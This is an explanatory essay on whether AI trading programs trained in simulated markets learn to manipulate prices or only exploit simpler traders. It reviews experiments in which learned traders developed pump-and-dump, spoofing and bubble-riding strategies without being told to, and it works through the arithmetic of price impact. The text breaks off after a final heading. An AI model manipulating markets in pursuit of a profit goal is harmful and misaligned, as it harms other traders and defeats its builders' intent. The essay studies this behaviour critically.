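# Whether AI traders trained in simulated markets learn to manipulate prices or exploit noise traders

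## Simulated markets, learned traders and what counts as manipulation

A simulated market is a computer program in which many small trading programs send orders to an artificial exchange, which matches the orders and so produces a price. Economists have used such markets for more than thirty years to study how prices form. Banks and university groups now also use them to test trading strategies before risking money, and to train new ones.

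A learned trader is a trading program that develops its strategy through evolution or trial-and-error training instead of following handwritten rules. The builder specifies the permitted actions and a goal, usually profit, and the program searches for a strategy. In some experiments, programs have learned conduct that a market regulator would recognise: buying to raise a price and then selling to the traders who followed, or placing orders that mislead others. In other experiments, they have just profited from the fixed habits of simpler traders. How far these results apply to real markets depends heavily on how the simulated market works and who else trades in it, and also on what counts as manipulation.

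### The order book

More than half of the world's financial markets match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, according to the survey *Limit order books* (2010) by Gould, Porter and colleagues. The book is the list of waiting offers to buy and sell, sorted by price. A limit order specifies a quantity and a price, for example "buy three lots at 1.48 dollars or less". If nobody will trade at that price, the order waits until somebody does or its owner cancels it. A market order trades at once against the best waiting orders. The highest waiting buy price is the bid and the lowest waiting sell price is the ask. The gap between them is the spread, and the mid price is halfway between them. Simulation studies often plot the mid price as "the price".

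In a small worked example from Gould and colleagues, the bid is $1.50 and the ask is $1.53. Buyers want two lots at $1.50, one at $1.49 and more at $1.48. Each row below shows how a single new order changes that same starting order book.

| New order | Bid | Ask | Mid price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 1.53 | 1.515 |
| Buy 3 lots at 1.48 | 1.50 | 1.53 | 1.515 |
| Buy 3 lots at 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.520 |
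| Sell 4 lots at 1.47 or better | 1.48 | 1.53 | 1.505 |

The sale of four lots uses up both lots at 1.50, the one at 1.49 and one of those at 1.48, so the seller receives 1.4925 on average and the mid price falls by a cent. That fall is the seller's price impact, the change in price caused by a trader's own orders. The impact is temporary if new buyers soon refill the gap, and then it affects only the price of that one sale. If the price stays down, the impact is permanent and also affects the prices of later trades.

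The buy order at 1.51 raises the mid price by half a cent without any trade taking place, and its owner can cancel it a moment later. The buy order at 1.48 doesn't change the mid price, but it makes demand look greater to an order-book reader, a trader who predicts prices from the waiting orders. Cancelling is common, so a cancelled order on its own is very weak evidence of manipulation. One hour of real exchange messages used in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) contained 41,554 new limit orders and 38,791 full or partial cancellations.

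The example also shows why quick trading for its own sake usually loses money. A trader who buys one lot at 1.53 and immediately sells it at 1.50 loses the three-cent spread. This is a round trip, a series of trades that starts and ends with no holding. To profit from round trips, a trader has to earn back the spread first.

### Who else trades there

Most simulations begin with a fundamental value, which is what the asset is "really" worth. Byrd (2019) points out in *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* that without some outside anchor, an artificial stock would have no reason to trade near $5 rather than $5,000. The programmer generates the series of values in advance, and the traders cannot change it and see at best a noisy version of it.

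The simplest trader in a simulated market is the zero-intelligence trader, which places random orders within set limits and infers nothing from prices or the order book. Gode and Sunder (1993) introduced the idea by replacing the human traders in market experiments with programs that submitted random bids and offers. With the single restriction that no program could sell below its cost or buy above its value, the auctions captured close to 100 percent of the possible gains from trade. They concluded that the structure of the auction, more than the cleverness of the people in it, produces much of a market's efficiency.

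Later researchers kept these traders in the background of their simulations but made them somewhat better informed. In Byrd's example, one such trader estimates the final value at 100 dollars, subtracts 0.20 because it already holds a unit and another would be worth less to it, subtracts a randomly drawn profit margin of 0.25, and bids 99.55. It also checks the best current quote and takes it if that immediately secures enough of the desired margin. Byrd concedes that this is no longer strictly zero intelligence.

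Other types follow more definite rules. A fundamental trader buys below the estimated value and sells above it. A trend follower buys after prices rise and sells after they fall. One common version compares the last 20 mid prices with the last 50. A market maker keeps orders on both sides of the book to try to earn the spread.

Some models blend these habits inside each trader. Chiarella, Iori and Perelló (2007), in *The Impact of Heterogeneous Trading Rules on the Limit Order Book*, use a forecast of roughly this form:

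expected return = [a · ln(F/P) + b · ln(P/P′) + c · e] / (a + b + c)

Here F is the fundamental value, P the current price, P′ an earlier price and e a random number. The weights a, b and c set how much the trader relies on value, trend and noise. An earlier model by Chiarella and Iori was the first of this kind, and *Agent-Based Simulation of a Perpetual Futures Market* (2025) builds on it.

Whether a price push attracts followers depends largely on the weights the programmer chooses for value and trend. Suppose a large buyer pushes the price from 100 to 102 while the value stays at 100. If a trader weights value and trend equally, and there is no noise, the two terms cancel and the forecast is no change. If the trader puts three times as much weight on trend as on value, the same formula forecasts a further rise of about 1 percent, and the trader buys.

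### Checking the market against real prices

Researchers judge an artificial market by whether its prices share the statistical regularities of real ones. Chakraborti, Muni Toke and colleagues (2009) list the most widely accepted of these regularities in *Econophysics*. Extreme price changes are much more frequent than they would be under a bell curve (the distribution of returns has "fat tails"). The direction of one price change is almost useless for predicting the direction of the next. The size of changes does persist, however, so turbulent and calm periods each come in clusters.

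Passing such checks is easier than it sounds. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, tested his artificial market for fat tails and volatility clustering. Kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, was 11.54, and the correlation between successive squared returns was 0.081. Both fall within the ranges Mizuta gives for real markets, but those ranges, about 1 to 100 for kurtosis and 0 to 0.2 for the correlation, are wide enough to include many quite different markets.

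Simulated markets fail some realism checks when the list of checks is longer. *Get Real* (Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, 2019) compared real American share data with two simulated markets, one with 100 zero-intelligence traders and the other with 50 of them plus 24 trend followers, 25 order-book readers and a market maker. Both markets had fat tails, and the mixed one came closer to the real data. Neither reproduced the near-zero correlation between successive returns, and in the mixed market trading thinned out at the open and the close, when real trading is heaviest.

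Price impact is the market regularity that matters most for studying manipulation, and a simulation can reproduce its shape but get its size wrong. *Neural Stochastic Agent-Based Limit Order Book Simulation* (2023) reports that an imbalance between buying and selling moved prices along a similar curve in simulated and real data, but the fitted slope was 0.25 in the simulation and 0.11 in reality. A trader that makes money by moving prices would face different conditions in the steeper simulated market than in the real one.

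These checks also test the background traders, not the learned trader added to the market. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation* (2020) computed the usual regularities on replayed market data with and without one learned trader, and they barely changed. That trader's only task was to execute an order cheaply, but it seems that a market can generally pass its realism tests no matter what a single learned trader in it does.

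### How a program finds a strategy

A genetic algorithm imitates natural selection. In Mizuta's version, each "gene" is a complete trading plan of 800 steps, and each step is to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The first 10,000 plans are random. The computer runs each plan in an identical copy of the market, with the same random numbers driving the other traders, and ranks the plans by profit. The best 400 pass unchanged into the next generation. Each of the rest has a 65 percent chance of being replaced by a splice of two plans from the best 400, in which a stretch of one replaces the same stretch of the other (crossover). Then each step in these 9,600 plans, spliced or not, has a 20 percent chance of being redrawn at random (mutation). Mizuta repeated this for 1,500 generations, or 15 million runs of the market. The procedure specifies no trading strategy and selects plans only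 by profit.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a strategy step by step as rewards come in. At each moment the program receives a description of the market, the state s, which might include recent prices and its own holdings. It picks an action a and collects a reward r, usually a gain or loss. In Q-learning, a common form of the method, the program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of all the reward that will follow from taking that action in that state, and corrects it after every step:

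Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The new state is s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The number α sets the size of each correction, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Early in training the program tries many actions at random; later it mostly takes the one with the highest estimate. Because each estimate takes in the estimated value of later steps, a purchase that loses money today can get a high estimate if profitable sales tend to follow, and the program does not need to model why they do. Vyetrenko and colleagues note the practical advantage that the builder does not have to know the rules for how the market responds to trades, because the program learns from repeated experience in the simulator instead.

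Trading strategies are usually tested with a backtest, a trial on recorded prices. Recorded prices do not react to the program's trades. As Mizuta argues, a program that trains only on them therefore cannot discover that its own buying raises the price, or that raising the price might be profitable.

Balch and colleagues tested how a large order affects prices in replayed and simulated markets. In the replay, they ran a real day's orders and inserted a market order twice the size of the best waiting quote. The price jumped and then drifted back towards its historical path, because the recorded orders could not respond to the change. They also put a large order into a simulated market of 100 zero-intelligence traders, running each simulation with and without the order on the same random numbers. The price in this market settled at a new level, because even these simple traders responded to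 the order. Some now held different amounts of stock and so valued the next unit differently, and some accepted whatever quote they found.

Balch and colleagues did not say which method was more realistic, because nobody can rerun a real market with one order removed, but they thought the lasting impact was closer to existing impact models. A learned trader whose scheme depends on others following it can therefore show a profit only in a simulated market where they are able to follow.

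### Exploitation, manipulation and instability

Exploitation means earning steadily from other traders' predictable errors, whether or not prices are distorted. Manipulation means artificially moving prices, or beliefs about them, to profit from the movement. Instability describes the market as a whole and includes large swings, crashes and long turbulent periods. Experiments with learned traders often produce more than one of these at once, and readers can easily mistake one for proof of another.

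*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) gives the clearest case of a trader profiting at others' expense without manipulation. In its model, an insider knows an asset's value. Noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to that value, place orders of random size. Market makers see only the sum of all orders and set the price at their best estimate of the value given that sum, so they break even on average. Because they cannot tell whose order is whose, the noise traders' orders hide the insider's.

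Write V for the standard deviation of the asset's value, U for that of the noise traders' total order, v for the true value and p₀ for the market makers' starting estimate. The price moves by an amount λ for each unit in the combined order. An insider who buys x units can expect a profit of

(v − p₀ − λx) · x

which is greatest at x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). The insider holds back, since every extra unit raises the price of all the others. Market makers allow for this behaviour, and the only consistent linear outcome is λ = V/(2U).

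If V is 2 dollars and U is 100 units, λ is 0.01, so each unit ordered moves the price by one cent. If the asset is worth 2 dollars more than the starting estimate, the insider buys 100 units, raises the price by 1 dollar on average, and makes an average of 1 dollar per unit, or 100 dollars. The insider's expected profit over all possible asset values, V²/(4λ), is also 100 dollars. This equals the noise traders' expected loss, λU² = 0.01 × 10,000, which is the cost of pushing the price against themselves. If U doubles, λ halves and the insider's expected profit rises to 200 dollars, while prices are no more volatile than before.

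Yet the insider has made the price more accurate. The variance of the market makers' uncertainty about the asset's value falls from 4 to 2, so the price now reflects half of the insider's private information. A learned trader seldom has inside knowledge of value, and its advantage is more likely to come from predictable patterns in how other programs trade. In either case, a steady profit from noise traders is not evidence that anyone has distorted a price.

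Kyle's model also shows when manipulation would become profitable. In the version with continuous trading, he finds that λ cannot fall over time in equilibrium, because the insider could then make unlimited profits by disturbing the price and unwinding afterwards. In a simplified example, a trader with no information buys 100 units in small parcels at λ = 0.01, which raises the price from $50 to $51 at an average cost of $50.50. Selling them at the same λ returns the price to $50 and yields an average of $50.50, so the trader makes nothing. If λ has halved before the sale, the price falls only to $50.50, the sales average $50.75, and the trader makes $25. The profit depends on the market responding less to the selling than to the buying, which can happen when trend followers are still buying as the manipulator sells.

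A rough test for manipulation is whether the trades would still be profitable if they had no effect on anyone's prices or beliefs. Kyle's insider would earn more, because price impact is a cost that limits the insider's trading, while a manipulator would earn nothing, because the profit comes from that effect. The test doesn't establish intent, which may also matter legally, but it distinguishes two sources of profit that can't be told apart from profit figures alone.

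In a pump and dump, one form of manipulation, a trader buys to raise the price and then sells at the higher price to traders who followed its lead. In spoofing, another form, a trader places orders it intends to cancel, so that others see demand or supply that isn't there. The buy order at 1.51 in the small book above would be a spoof if its owner wanted only to raise the quotes, sell to someone who trusted them, and cancel it. Spoofing can fool only traders that use the order book.

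Benchmark manipulation doesn't require a victim in the order book. A benchmark is a reference price, such as a day's closing price, that is used to settle other contracts, and the manipulator trades to move it. For example, a manipulator might hold a contract on 10,000 units that pays one dollar per unit for every dollar the mid price falls. If one lot is one unit, the four-lot sale in the same small book brings in 9 cents less than four lots would at the original mid price, but it lowers the mid price by one cent, which earns the manipulator 100 dollars on the contract.

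Prices can become unstable without any manipulation. Chiarella and colleagues simulated 5,000 traders over 200,000 steps, repeated the simulation 100 times, and varied only the mix of trading strategies. With only noise trading, the price wandered without regard to fundamental value. When they added value-based trading, the price followed fundamental value closely. When they also added trend following, large jumps appeared, and as its weight grew, the tails of the return distribution became as fat as those of real markets or fatter. Most of the large moves happened when there were wide gaps between the waiting orders in the book. Every trader in the model followed a fixed rule, and none was trying to move the price. A volatile price chart from an experiment with a learned trader is therefore weak evidence of manipulation until it is compared with a chart of the same market without that trader.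 Conversely, manipulation that moved a benchmark by a cent would barely show on the chart.

There are three competing interpretations of the experiments. The first is that they warn us that a program with no goal but profit can learn to manipulate prices without anyone intending it. The second is that they mostly reflect how researchers built the markets, since simulated traders programmed to chase trends or trust the order book are easy to mislead. The third is that the greater danger is many traders learning at once, because their combined behaviour can do harm even if no single program tries to move a price.

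## The view that profit-seeking traders will find manipulation unprompted

The first interpretation is based on incentives. If other traders react to prices, a trader's most profitable plan can be to move the price. A program that searches for profit, and whose own orders move the price during training, will then tend to find that plan whatever its builder intended.

Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, was already worried in 2016 that trading programs might learn to manipulate markets unprompted. *AI Researcher Michael Wellman* (Kumar, 2016) explains the concern through arbitrage, buying something in one market and selling it at once in another where the price is higher. A program that finds a share at $30 in one place and $32 in another makes $2. A price gap the program created counts the same toward its goal as one that was already there, so it might learn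 on its own to create gaps with misleading orders.

In slides for a talk, Wellman (2016) sorted arbitrage programs into four levels of aggression. Programs at the lowest level only look for price gaps. Those at the second level widen the gaps by setting off market movements, for instance by spoofing. Those at the third create new opportunities by inventing financial instruments or deliberately fragmenting a market, and those at the fourth maliciously subvert markets. He proposed that researchers build public versions that search but never trade, as an early warning of what private programs might be finding.

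Legal scholars have taken up the same idea. In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, Azzutti and Stiehl (2021) summarise a law-journal article they wrote with Wolf-Georg Ringe. They argue that self-learning trading programs can discover both old and new forms of market abuse without anyone programming or instructing them to, but concede that most algorithmic trading still mixes human and machine decisions. Their case relies on other researchers' findings, so it is about as strong as the experiments behind those findings.

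### What a price push earns

Suppose a trader buys ten shares one at a time, and each purchase raises the price by 0.1, so that the price goes from 100 to 101. The trader pays 100.1 for the first share and 101.0 for the last, or 1,005.5 in total. Trend followers see the rise and buy too. The trader then sells the ten shares one at a time, and each sale lowers the price by 0.1. Whether the trader makes a profit depends on how much the followers' buying raised the price.

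| Rise added by followers | Price when selling starts | Proceeds of sale | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101.0 | 1,004.5 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 101.1 | 1,005.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 101.5 | 1,009.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 103.0 | 1,024.5 | 19 |

Without followers, the round trip loses 1, the cost of trading back and forth. The plan breaks even if followers add just a tenth of the trader's own push. The profit also grows faster than the purchase. If followers always add twice the trader's own push, buying 20 shares instead of 10 raises the profit from 19 to 78.

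This helps to explain why a blind search might find the plan. When followers react strongly, even a program that just happens to buy a little more early and sell a little more later earns something extra, and both evolution and Q-learning build on such small gains.

The argument is weaker if followers react weakly. Suppose they raise the price by only a fifth as much as the trader does. Buying ten shares then earns 1, but buying two loses 0.12. A program that begins with small experiments would learn that buying to push up the price loses money, and it might never try the larger, profitable purchase. So even when a profitable manipulation exists, a program may not find it. Whether it does depends on how strongly followers react and how the program explores.

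### Mizuta's experiment

Mizuta tested whether a program would discover manipulation when its builder did not intend it to. He filled an artificial market with 900 "normal" traders. Each forecasts the next return from value, trend and noise, much as in the formula from Chiarella and colleagues. The weights on these terms vary between traders, up to a maximum for each term.

Mizuta added one trader to this market and trained it with the genetic algorithm described earlier. The algorithm searched for the most profitable list of 800 actions over 15 million runs of the market.

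In the best-performing list, the program buys early. Its purchases raise the price, and the normal traders, whose forecasts take the recent rise into account, start to buy too. Their orders push the price higher, and the program then sells to them. This is a pump and dump, which Mizuta classed as market manipulation.

The program manipulates the market with a simple timetable of purchases and sales. It takes no information about prices, has no representation of the other traders, and cannot change course if the price fails to rise. Only the order of its trades reflects how trend followers behave, and that order survived because the search discarded timetables with a different order, which earned less. The search therefore arrived at manipulation without needing a concept of it.

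Mizuta then repeated the search with one change, which was that the program's trades no longer moved the price, just as trades don't in a backtest. This time the program simply exploited other traders' errors, buying only when the price was below fundamental value and keeping the shares. It did so because Mizuta's scoring valued any shares left at the end at their fundamental value. If that value is 100, a share bought at 99 counts as a gain of 1 without being sold.

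The comparison is the best part of the study because it kept the goal, the search method and the other traders the same. The buy-then-sell pattern appeared only when the program's own orders could move the price, so it is hard to argue that genetic algorithms produce it in every market. A trading firm that switches from recorded prices to an interactive simulator for more realistic training also gives its program the feedback it needs to learn this pattern.

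### How much one run can establish

Mizuta ran the whole search only once. The 15 million market runs are steps within that search, so they provide little evidence about whether a second search, with a different random starting population, would find the same strategy. Genetic algorithms can reach quite different solutions from different starting populations. Some searches might produce a pump and dump, and others a patient strategy of buying below value. A dozen repetitions would have given at least a rough idea of how often each occurs.

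The claim in Mizuta's abstract that the program found manipulation to be "an optimal investment strategy" has a related problem. With three choices at each of 800 steps, there are about 10 to the power of 381 possible timetables, and the search tried at most 15 million. It returned the best timetable it tried, and nobody knows how far that is from the best possible one.

A more serious worry is that every list faced the same random numbers in every generation. Mizuta had a good reason for this, since two lists are easier to compare under the same conditions. But it also meant that the same list of actions would always produce the same prices. If a burst of random buying was due at step 500, a list that happened to sell then would score well in every generation and spread. So the evolved timetable could be a general method for leading trend followers, or it could be partly fitted to one sequence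 of random numbers. If it kept most of its profit when run with new random numbers, that would show that the method is general.

I expect the general shape to hold up better in such a test than the exact timing, because a price rise that attracts trend followers doesn't depend on luck.

 The size of the profit is another matter.

The other traders were also unusually prone to follow price moves. The maximum weight on past returns was 100, against 1 on fundamental value. If the weights are spread evenly up to those limits, only about one trader in 200 gives more weight to value than to trend, or four or five of the 900. A trader in the middle of both ranges has weights of 50 and 0.5. If a push lifts the price from 100 to 102 while the value stays at 100, that trader forecasts a further rise of about 1.9 percent, almost as large as the push. This market is close to the bottom row of the earlier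 table. Mizuta's single result doesn't show how low the weight on trend could go before the pump and dump stopped being profitable.

Trading cost nothing beyond the spread. In the ten-share example, which involves 20 trades, a fee of 0.95 per trade would wipe out the profit of 19. That is nearly 1 percent of the price, so ordinary fees wouldn't make manipulation unprofitable when other traders follow that eagerly. Fees would matter a good deal where followers add 0.5, because 0.2 per trade would then be enough to wipe out the profit.

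Mizuta valued leftover shares at fundamental value, which made manipulation harder to profit from but also less risky. If Mizuta had valued them at the market price, the program could have pushed the price up just before the end and booked a paper gain without selling to anybody. Instead, it could profit from a raised price only by finding buyers at that price. The risk was lower because a real manipulator who attracts no followers has to sell the shares for whatever the market will pay, while Mizuta's program could count on their full fundamental value.

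Mizuta answers the complaint about a single run by saying that one case is enough to show that something is possible. One clear example does show that a program can arrive at manipulation without its builder asking for it, and the control makes this example fairly clear. But the incentive argument is that profit-seeking learners will tend to find manipulation, and one search in one market with very eager followers isn't enough to establish a tendency. Mizuta also concludes that regulators should oblige builders to prevent such behaviour, which seems to require some idea of how likely it is.

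The conference version, a six-page paper for an IEEE symposium on computational intelligence, doesn't appear to change this. Mizuta kept the same abstract, which doesn't mention further runs. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication with the same 900 traders and new random numbers, although repeating the experiment looks like it would take little computing power.

### Other learners that pushed the price

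Support for the incentive argument therefore has to come from other experiments. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2023) reports that a simple profit-maximising learner learned to spoof on its own. Two other projects are closer to Mizuta's pump and dump.

The first comes from Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, who simulate markets in which several informed programs learn together. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, writes that after good news about an asset, these programs buy until the price has risen further than the news justifies, then reduce their holdings as the price returns to the true value. Their profit comes from momentum traders, or trend followers. The researchers did not instruct the programs to do this. As in Mizuta's market, the programs buy first and sell to those who follow, but here the push begins with a real change in value. That would make it harder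 for an outside observer to distinguish from ordinary buying on good news.

These results also limit the claim that any learning program will find manipulation. The programs that pushed prices had a planning component, which helps them anticipate how today's trades will change tomorrow's conditions. Goldstein contrasts them with "reactive" Q-learning, the basic kind that only adjusts to past outcomes, which behaved differently. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, adds that the programs settled on creating and exploiting bubbles when trend following was strong. That fits the arithmetic above, in which small pushes are unprofitable when trend following is weak.

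The second project has no followers at all. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, replaced the crowd of simulated traders with an equation for price impact. An order for v units moves the price permanently by

θ · v^δ

upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale, and random movements come on top. The trader also pays a temporary cost of κ · v per unit on each trade. The main settings are θ = 0.0001, κ = 0.0003 and δ = 0.1.

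Manipulation is possible because δ is low, which means a large order moves the price little more than a small one. An order for 20 units moves it only 1.35 times as far as an order for one unit. Twenty separate purchases of one unit therefore push the price up about 15 times as far as a single sale of 20 units pushes it down. Kyle's condition for profitable manipulation, that the market responds less to the selling than to the buying, holds here solely because of the shape of price impact. With δ = 1 and the other settings unchanged, every round trip would lose money on average.

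The program had 21 steps and had to finish with no holding. For a trader that buys v units in each of the first 20 steps and sells everything in the last, the paper's equations give an expected profit of

0.021 · v^1.1 − 0.126 · v²

The first term is the gain from the rising price and the second is the temporary cost. Buying about 0.07 units per step earns the most, roughly 0.0005. Buying one unit per step loses about 0.105. The program could trade up to 15 units per step, so it had to learn to trade very small amounts.

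Tsaknaki and colleagues trained a neural network on 500 practice episodes. Its only inputs were its holding, the time and the price. Early in training it bought and sold without any pattern. Later it bought in the first 20 steps and sold in the last, and its trades became smaller. Four separate training runs gave the same result, which is more repetition than Mizuta reports.

At medium volatility, the learned strategy made money. It also beat a rival method that had the correct equations but had to estimate their parameters from 500 or 5,000 past orders. The rival estimated δ poorly. From 500 orders at medium volatility, it put δ at 0.79 instead of 0.1, and overestimating δ leads to smaller positions and less profit. The learner did better without estimating δ, which supports the incentive argument because it suggests a program can profit from a market weakness that nobody has managed to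 measure.

The reward in this experiment complicates the result. As printed, the reward at each step is the price times the quantity bought, minus the temporary cost, so a purchase is rewarded in itself. Tsaknaki and colleagues acknowledge that the program's tendency to buy follows from this formula, and when they reversed the sign of the price-times-quantity term, it learned to sell first instead. Both directions can be profitable, because the impact equation treats purchases and sales alike. But a reward that favours trading in one direction, combined with a rule that the program must end holding nothing, already explains much of the buy-then-sell pattern. It's not clear how much the program had left to discover beyond the size of its trades.

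Volatility also makes a profitable strategy harder to find. The highest of the three levels, 0.0168 per step, is the realistic one, based on Microsoft shares in April 2018. At that level, the learner made no statistically significant profit in 1,000 test runs, and neither did an optimiser that knew the true equations and parameters. When a trader buys 0.07 units per step, chance typically moves the result by about 0.06 in either direction, more than a hundred times the expected profit. The trader would have to repeat this plan roughly 60,000 times to tell the profit from luck.

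## The view that the findings reflect how the simulated market was built

An AI trader can find only the sources of profit that exist in its market, and in a simulated market the modeller decides what those are. If the rules make it profitable to push the price, a trader that searches long enough will probably learn to do so. Its manipulation would then be evidence about the rules the modeller wrote, but only weak evidence about real exchanges.

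Nobody seems to have published this argument in full as an answer to the experiments. Its core comes from financial mathematicians, who treated profitable manipulation as a fault in a market model well before anyone trained a program to look for it. The rest comes from caveats that experimenters have given about their own simulations.

### Round trips that profit from price impact alone

Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, asked when a trader with no information about an asset could make money just by moving its price. They call a round trip a price manipulation if its expected profit is above zero. This definition doesn't depend on the trader's intent or on whether anyone is misled. Their main result is that when permanent price impact works the same way throughout the trading period, such profits are ruled out only if the impact is linear, meaning proportional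 to order size.

Suppose a share costs $50 and buying one share raises the price permanently by one cent. If impact is linear, selling four shares at once lowers the price by four cents. If impact grows with the square root of order size, the same sale lowers it by only two cents. A trader buys 100 shares one at a time and sells them in 25 blocks of four.

| Permanent impact | Price after buying | Price after selling | Paid | Received | Profit |
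|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $51.00 | $50.00 | $5,050.50 | $5,048.00 | −$2.50 |
| Square root | $51.00 | $50.50 | $5,050.50 | $5,074.00 | $23.50 |

Under square-root impact, the trader makes $23.50 even though nobody followed its purchases. The price ends 50 cents higher than it began, and the trader can repeat the strategy from there. Doubling the number of purchases and blocks raises the profit to $97, about four times as much.

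Huberman and Stanzl prove their result with trades like these. If buying moves the price further than selling the same amount, the trader buys repeatedly and then sells repeatedly. If large orders move the price less than proportionally, as in the table, the trader buys in small orders and sells in large ones. If they move it more than proportionally, the trader does the reverse. The gain grows with the square of the number of trades, faster than the risk or the fees, so expected profit has no upper limit. They consider such a market unviable because a trader who understood it would want to trade without limit.

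Temporary impact doesn't remove the opportunity for a profitable round trip. *Dynamical models of market impact and algorithms for order execution* (Gatheral and Schied, 2011) gives a short proof. If a round trip would profit without temporary costs, making each phase last ten times as long at the same trading speeds raises those costs tenfold but raises the gain from permanent impact a hundredfold. A long enough version of the trade is therefore always profitable on average.

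Linear price impact doesn't fully prevent manipulation either, because the size of the impact can change over time. Huberman and Stanzl describe a market with three trading periods and a starting price of $10, where each share bought raises the price by $1 in the first two periods and trades have no effect in the third. A trader who buys three shares at $13 and three at $16, then sells all six at $16, makes $9. Kyle's model rules out this kind of manipulation by not letting price impact (λ) fall.

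A modeller can also make manipulation possible through the choice of how price impact fades. Gatheral (2010), in *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, showed that exponential fading, in which the same fraction of the remaining impact disappears each period, can rule out manipulation only if impact is linear. Many models assume exponential fading because it is convenient. *Dynamical models* reports that a large class of impact models permits manipulation, so a modeller who uses a standard formula without checking it may well make manipulation possible by accident.

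### Openings that modellers close, leave or overlook

Some modellers check for these openings and close them. *Option market making with hedging-induced market impact* (2025) describes a dealer whose own hedging trades move prices, and proves that no round trip in its underlying market can profit from trading alone. It also rules out transaction-triggered manipulation, in which someone who wants to sell gets a better result by buying some shares along the way. A program trained in that market would have no such strategy to find.

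Other modellers assume that nobody reacts to the program's trades. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) trains programs against recorded orders whose owners never change or withdraw them in response, and acknowledges that this assumes negligible price impact. The sceptical argument therefore applies to reassuring results as well, because a program has no chance to learn to lead other traders in such a market.

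Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, studied how a trader exploits a market that leaves room for manipulation. Their market has 20,000 small traders who become more likely to buy after the price has risen over five days. A neural network controls one large trader, and an evolutionary search tunes the network to maximize the trader's return over 2,000 trading days. After training, the large trader buys for about 26 days, pushes the price up for about 38 days by buying and selling at the same time, and sells over the next 130 days. It completes about nine cycles, with an average return of 37.7 percent across 20 random seeds.

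Zhou and colleagues then replaced their market with a simplified set of equations and removed the small traders. The cycles continued at almost the same size, with price swings of 2.17 percent instead of 2.27 percent. The large trader's rule for adjusting its holding, together with the impact formula, was enough to sustain the cycles without anyone following the trader. When they replaced square-root impact with linear impact, the sustained cycles disappeared.

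The simulated market has square-root price impact, and each day it pulls the price back towards its starting value by about 1 percent of the gap, which is close to exponential decay. Gatheral's result would have predicted an opportunity for manipulation in such a market, which seems to strongly support the sceptical view.

But the comparison with linear impact doesn't isolate the shape of impact as well as the paper's title suggests. For an order worth 1 percent of normal daily volume, the linear formula gives a price change a tenth as large as the square-root formula does, so the test changed the strength of impact along with its shape. Zhou and colleagues also contradict themselves about the linear case, saying in the abstract that linear impact makes the market of small traders unconditionally stable and in a later passage that it makes that market unstable at moderate levels of herding.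 They note that a trader can profit even without sustained cycles, so the disappearance of the cycles doesn't show that manipulation stopped being profitable.

A modeller can also miss a flaw that traders could exploit because the simulator has no explicit formula for price impact. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) examines LOBGAN, a neural network trained on real data to generate the next order from recent market conditions. Its price movements look realistic when it runs alone, and after a series of market orders the price roughly follows the path found in studies of real trading. But a large waiting buy order moves LOBGAN's price more than market orders do, because the network relies too heavily on order-book imbalance, the share of waiting orders on the buying side.

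A program trained in LOBGAN could therefore learn that displaying a large order is an unusually powerful way to move the price. It might appear to have learned spoofing, but its behavior would come from an error in the simulator. Checking that the simulated prices look real wouldn't expose the error, because it appears only when someone places a large order.

### The two-speed round trip

Tsaknaki and colleagues chose an impact formula that they knew to contain an opening, which makes their experiment the easiest one to check. Write f(v) for the permanent price change caused by an order for v units, which is θ · v^δ upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale. Their formula for the expected cash flow of a round trip can then be rearranged as

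expected profit = Σ f(v_t) · q_t − κ · Σ v_t²

Here v_t is the quantity bought at step t (negative for a sale), and q_t is the holding just after that trade. The first sum is the total effect of price changes on the value of the holding. Purchases raise that value, and sales lower the value of whatever remains. The second sum is the temporary cost.

Before training anything, Tsaknaki and colleagues calculated the best plan for buying at one constant speed and selling at another. With their settings (21 steps, δ = 0.1, θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003), the plan is to buy about 0.18 units in each of the first 18 steps and sell about 1.10 units in each of the last three.

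The price rise during the buying adds 0.00265 to the value of the holding. The sales reduce that gain by 0.00033 and temporary costs reduce it by another 0.00127, leaving an expected profit of about 0.001.

The plan is profitable only at a small scale. If the trader doubles every order, the gain from permanent impact slightly more than doubles but the temporary cost quadruples, which turns the profit into a loss of about 0.0001.

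With linear impact and the same coefficients, the profit formula simplifies to

expected profit = −(κ − θ/2) · Σ v_t² = −0.00025 · Σ v_t²

Squares are never negative, so every round trip loses money. The 18-and-3 plan that gained about 0.001 now loses about 0.001. Whether a profitable round trip exists therefore depends on one parameter that the modeller chooses, the exponent δ.

The size of the temporary cost matters too. If κ were below 0.00005, the bracket would be negative and every round trip would make money, even with linear impact. This is because each trade in this model goes through at the price before its own permanent impact, so a buyer gains from the price rise on the units just bought and would pay almost nothing in temporary cost.

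Even among curved impact functions, the choice of exponent makes a large difference. With a square-root function (δ = 0.5) and the other settings unchanged, the best two-speed plan gains only about 0.00006. With an exponent of 0.1, which describes a market where an order's size hardly affects its price impact, the gain is nearly 20 times as large.

### How volatility hides the profit

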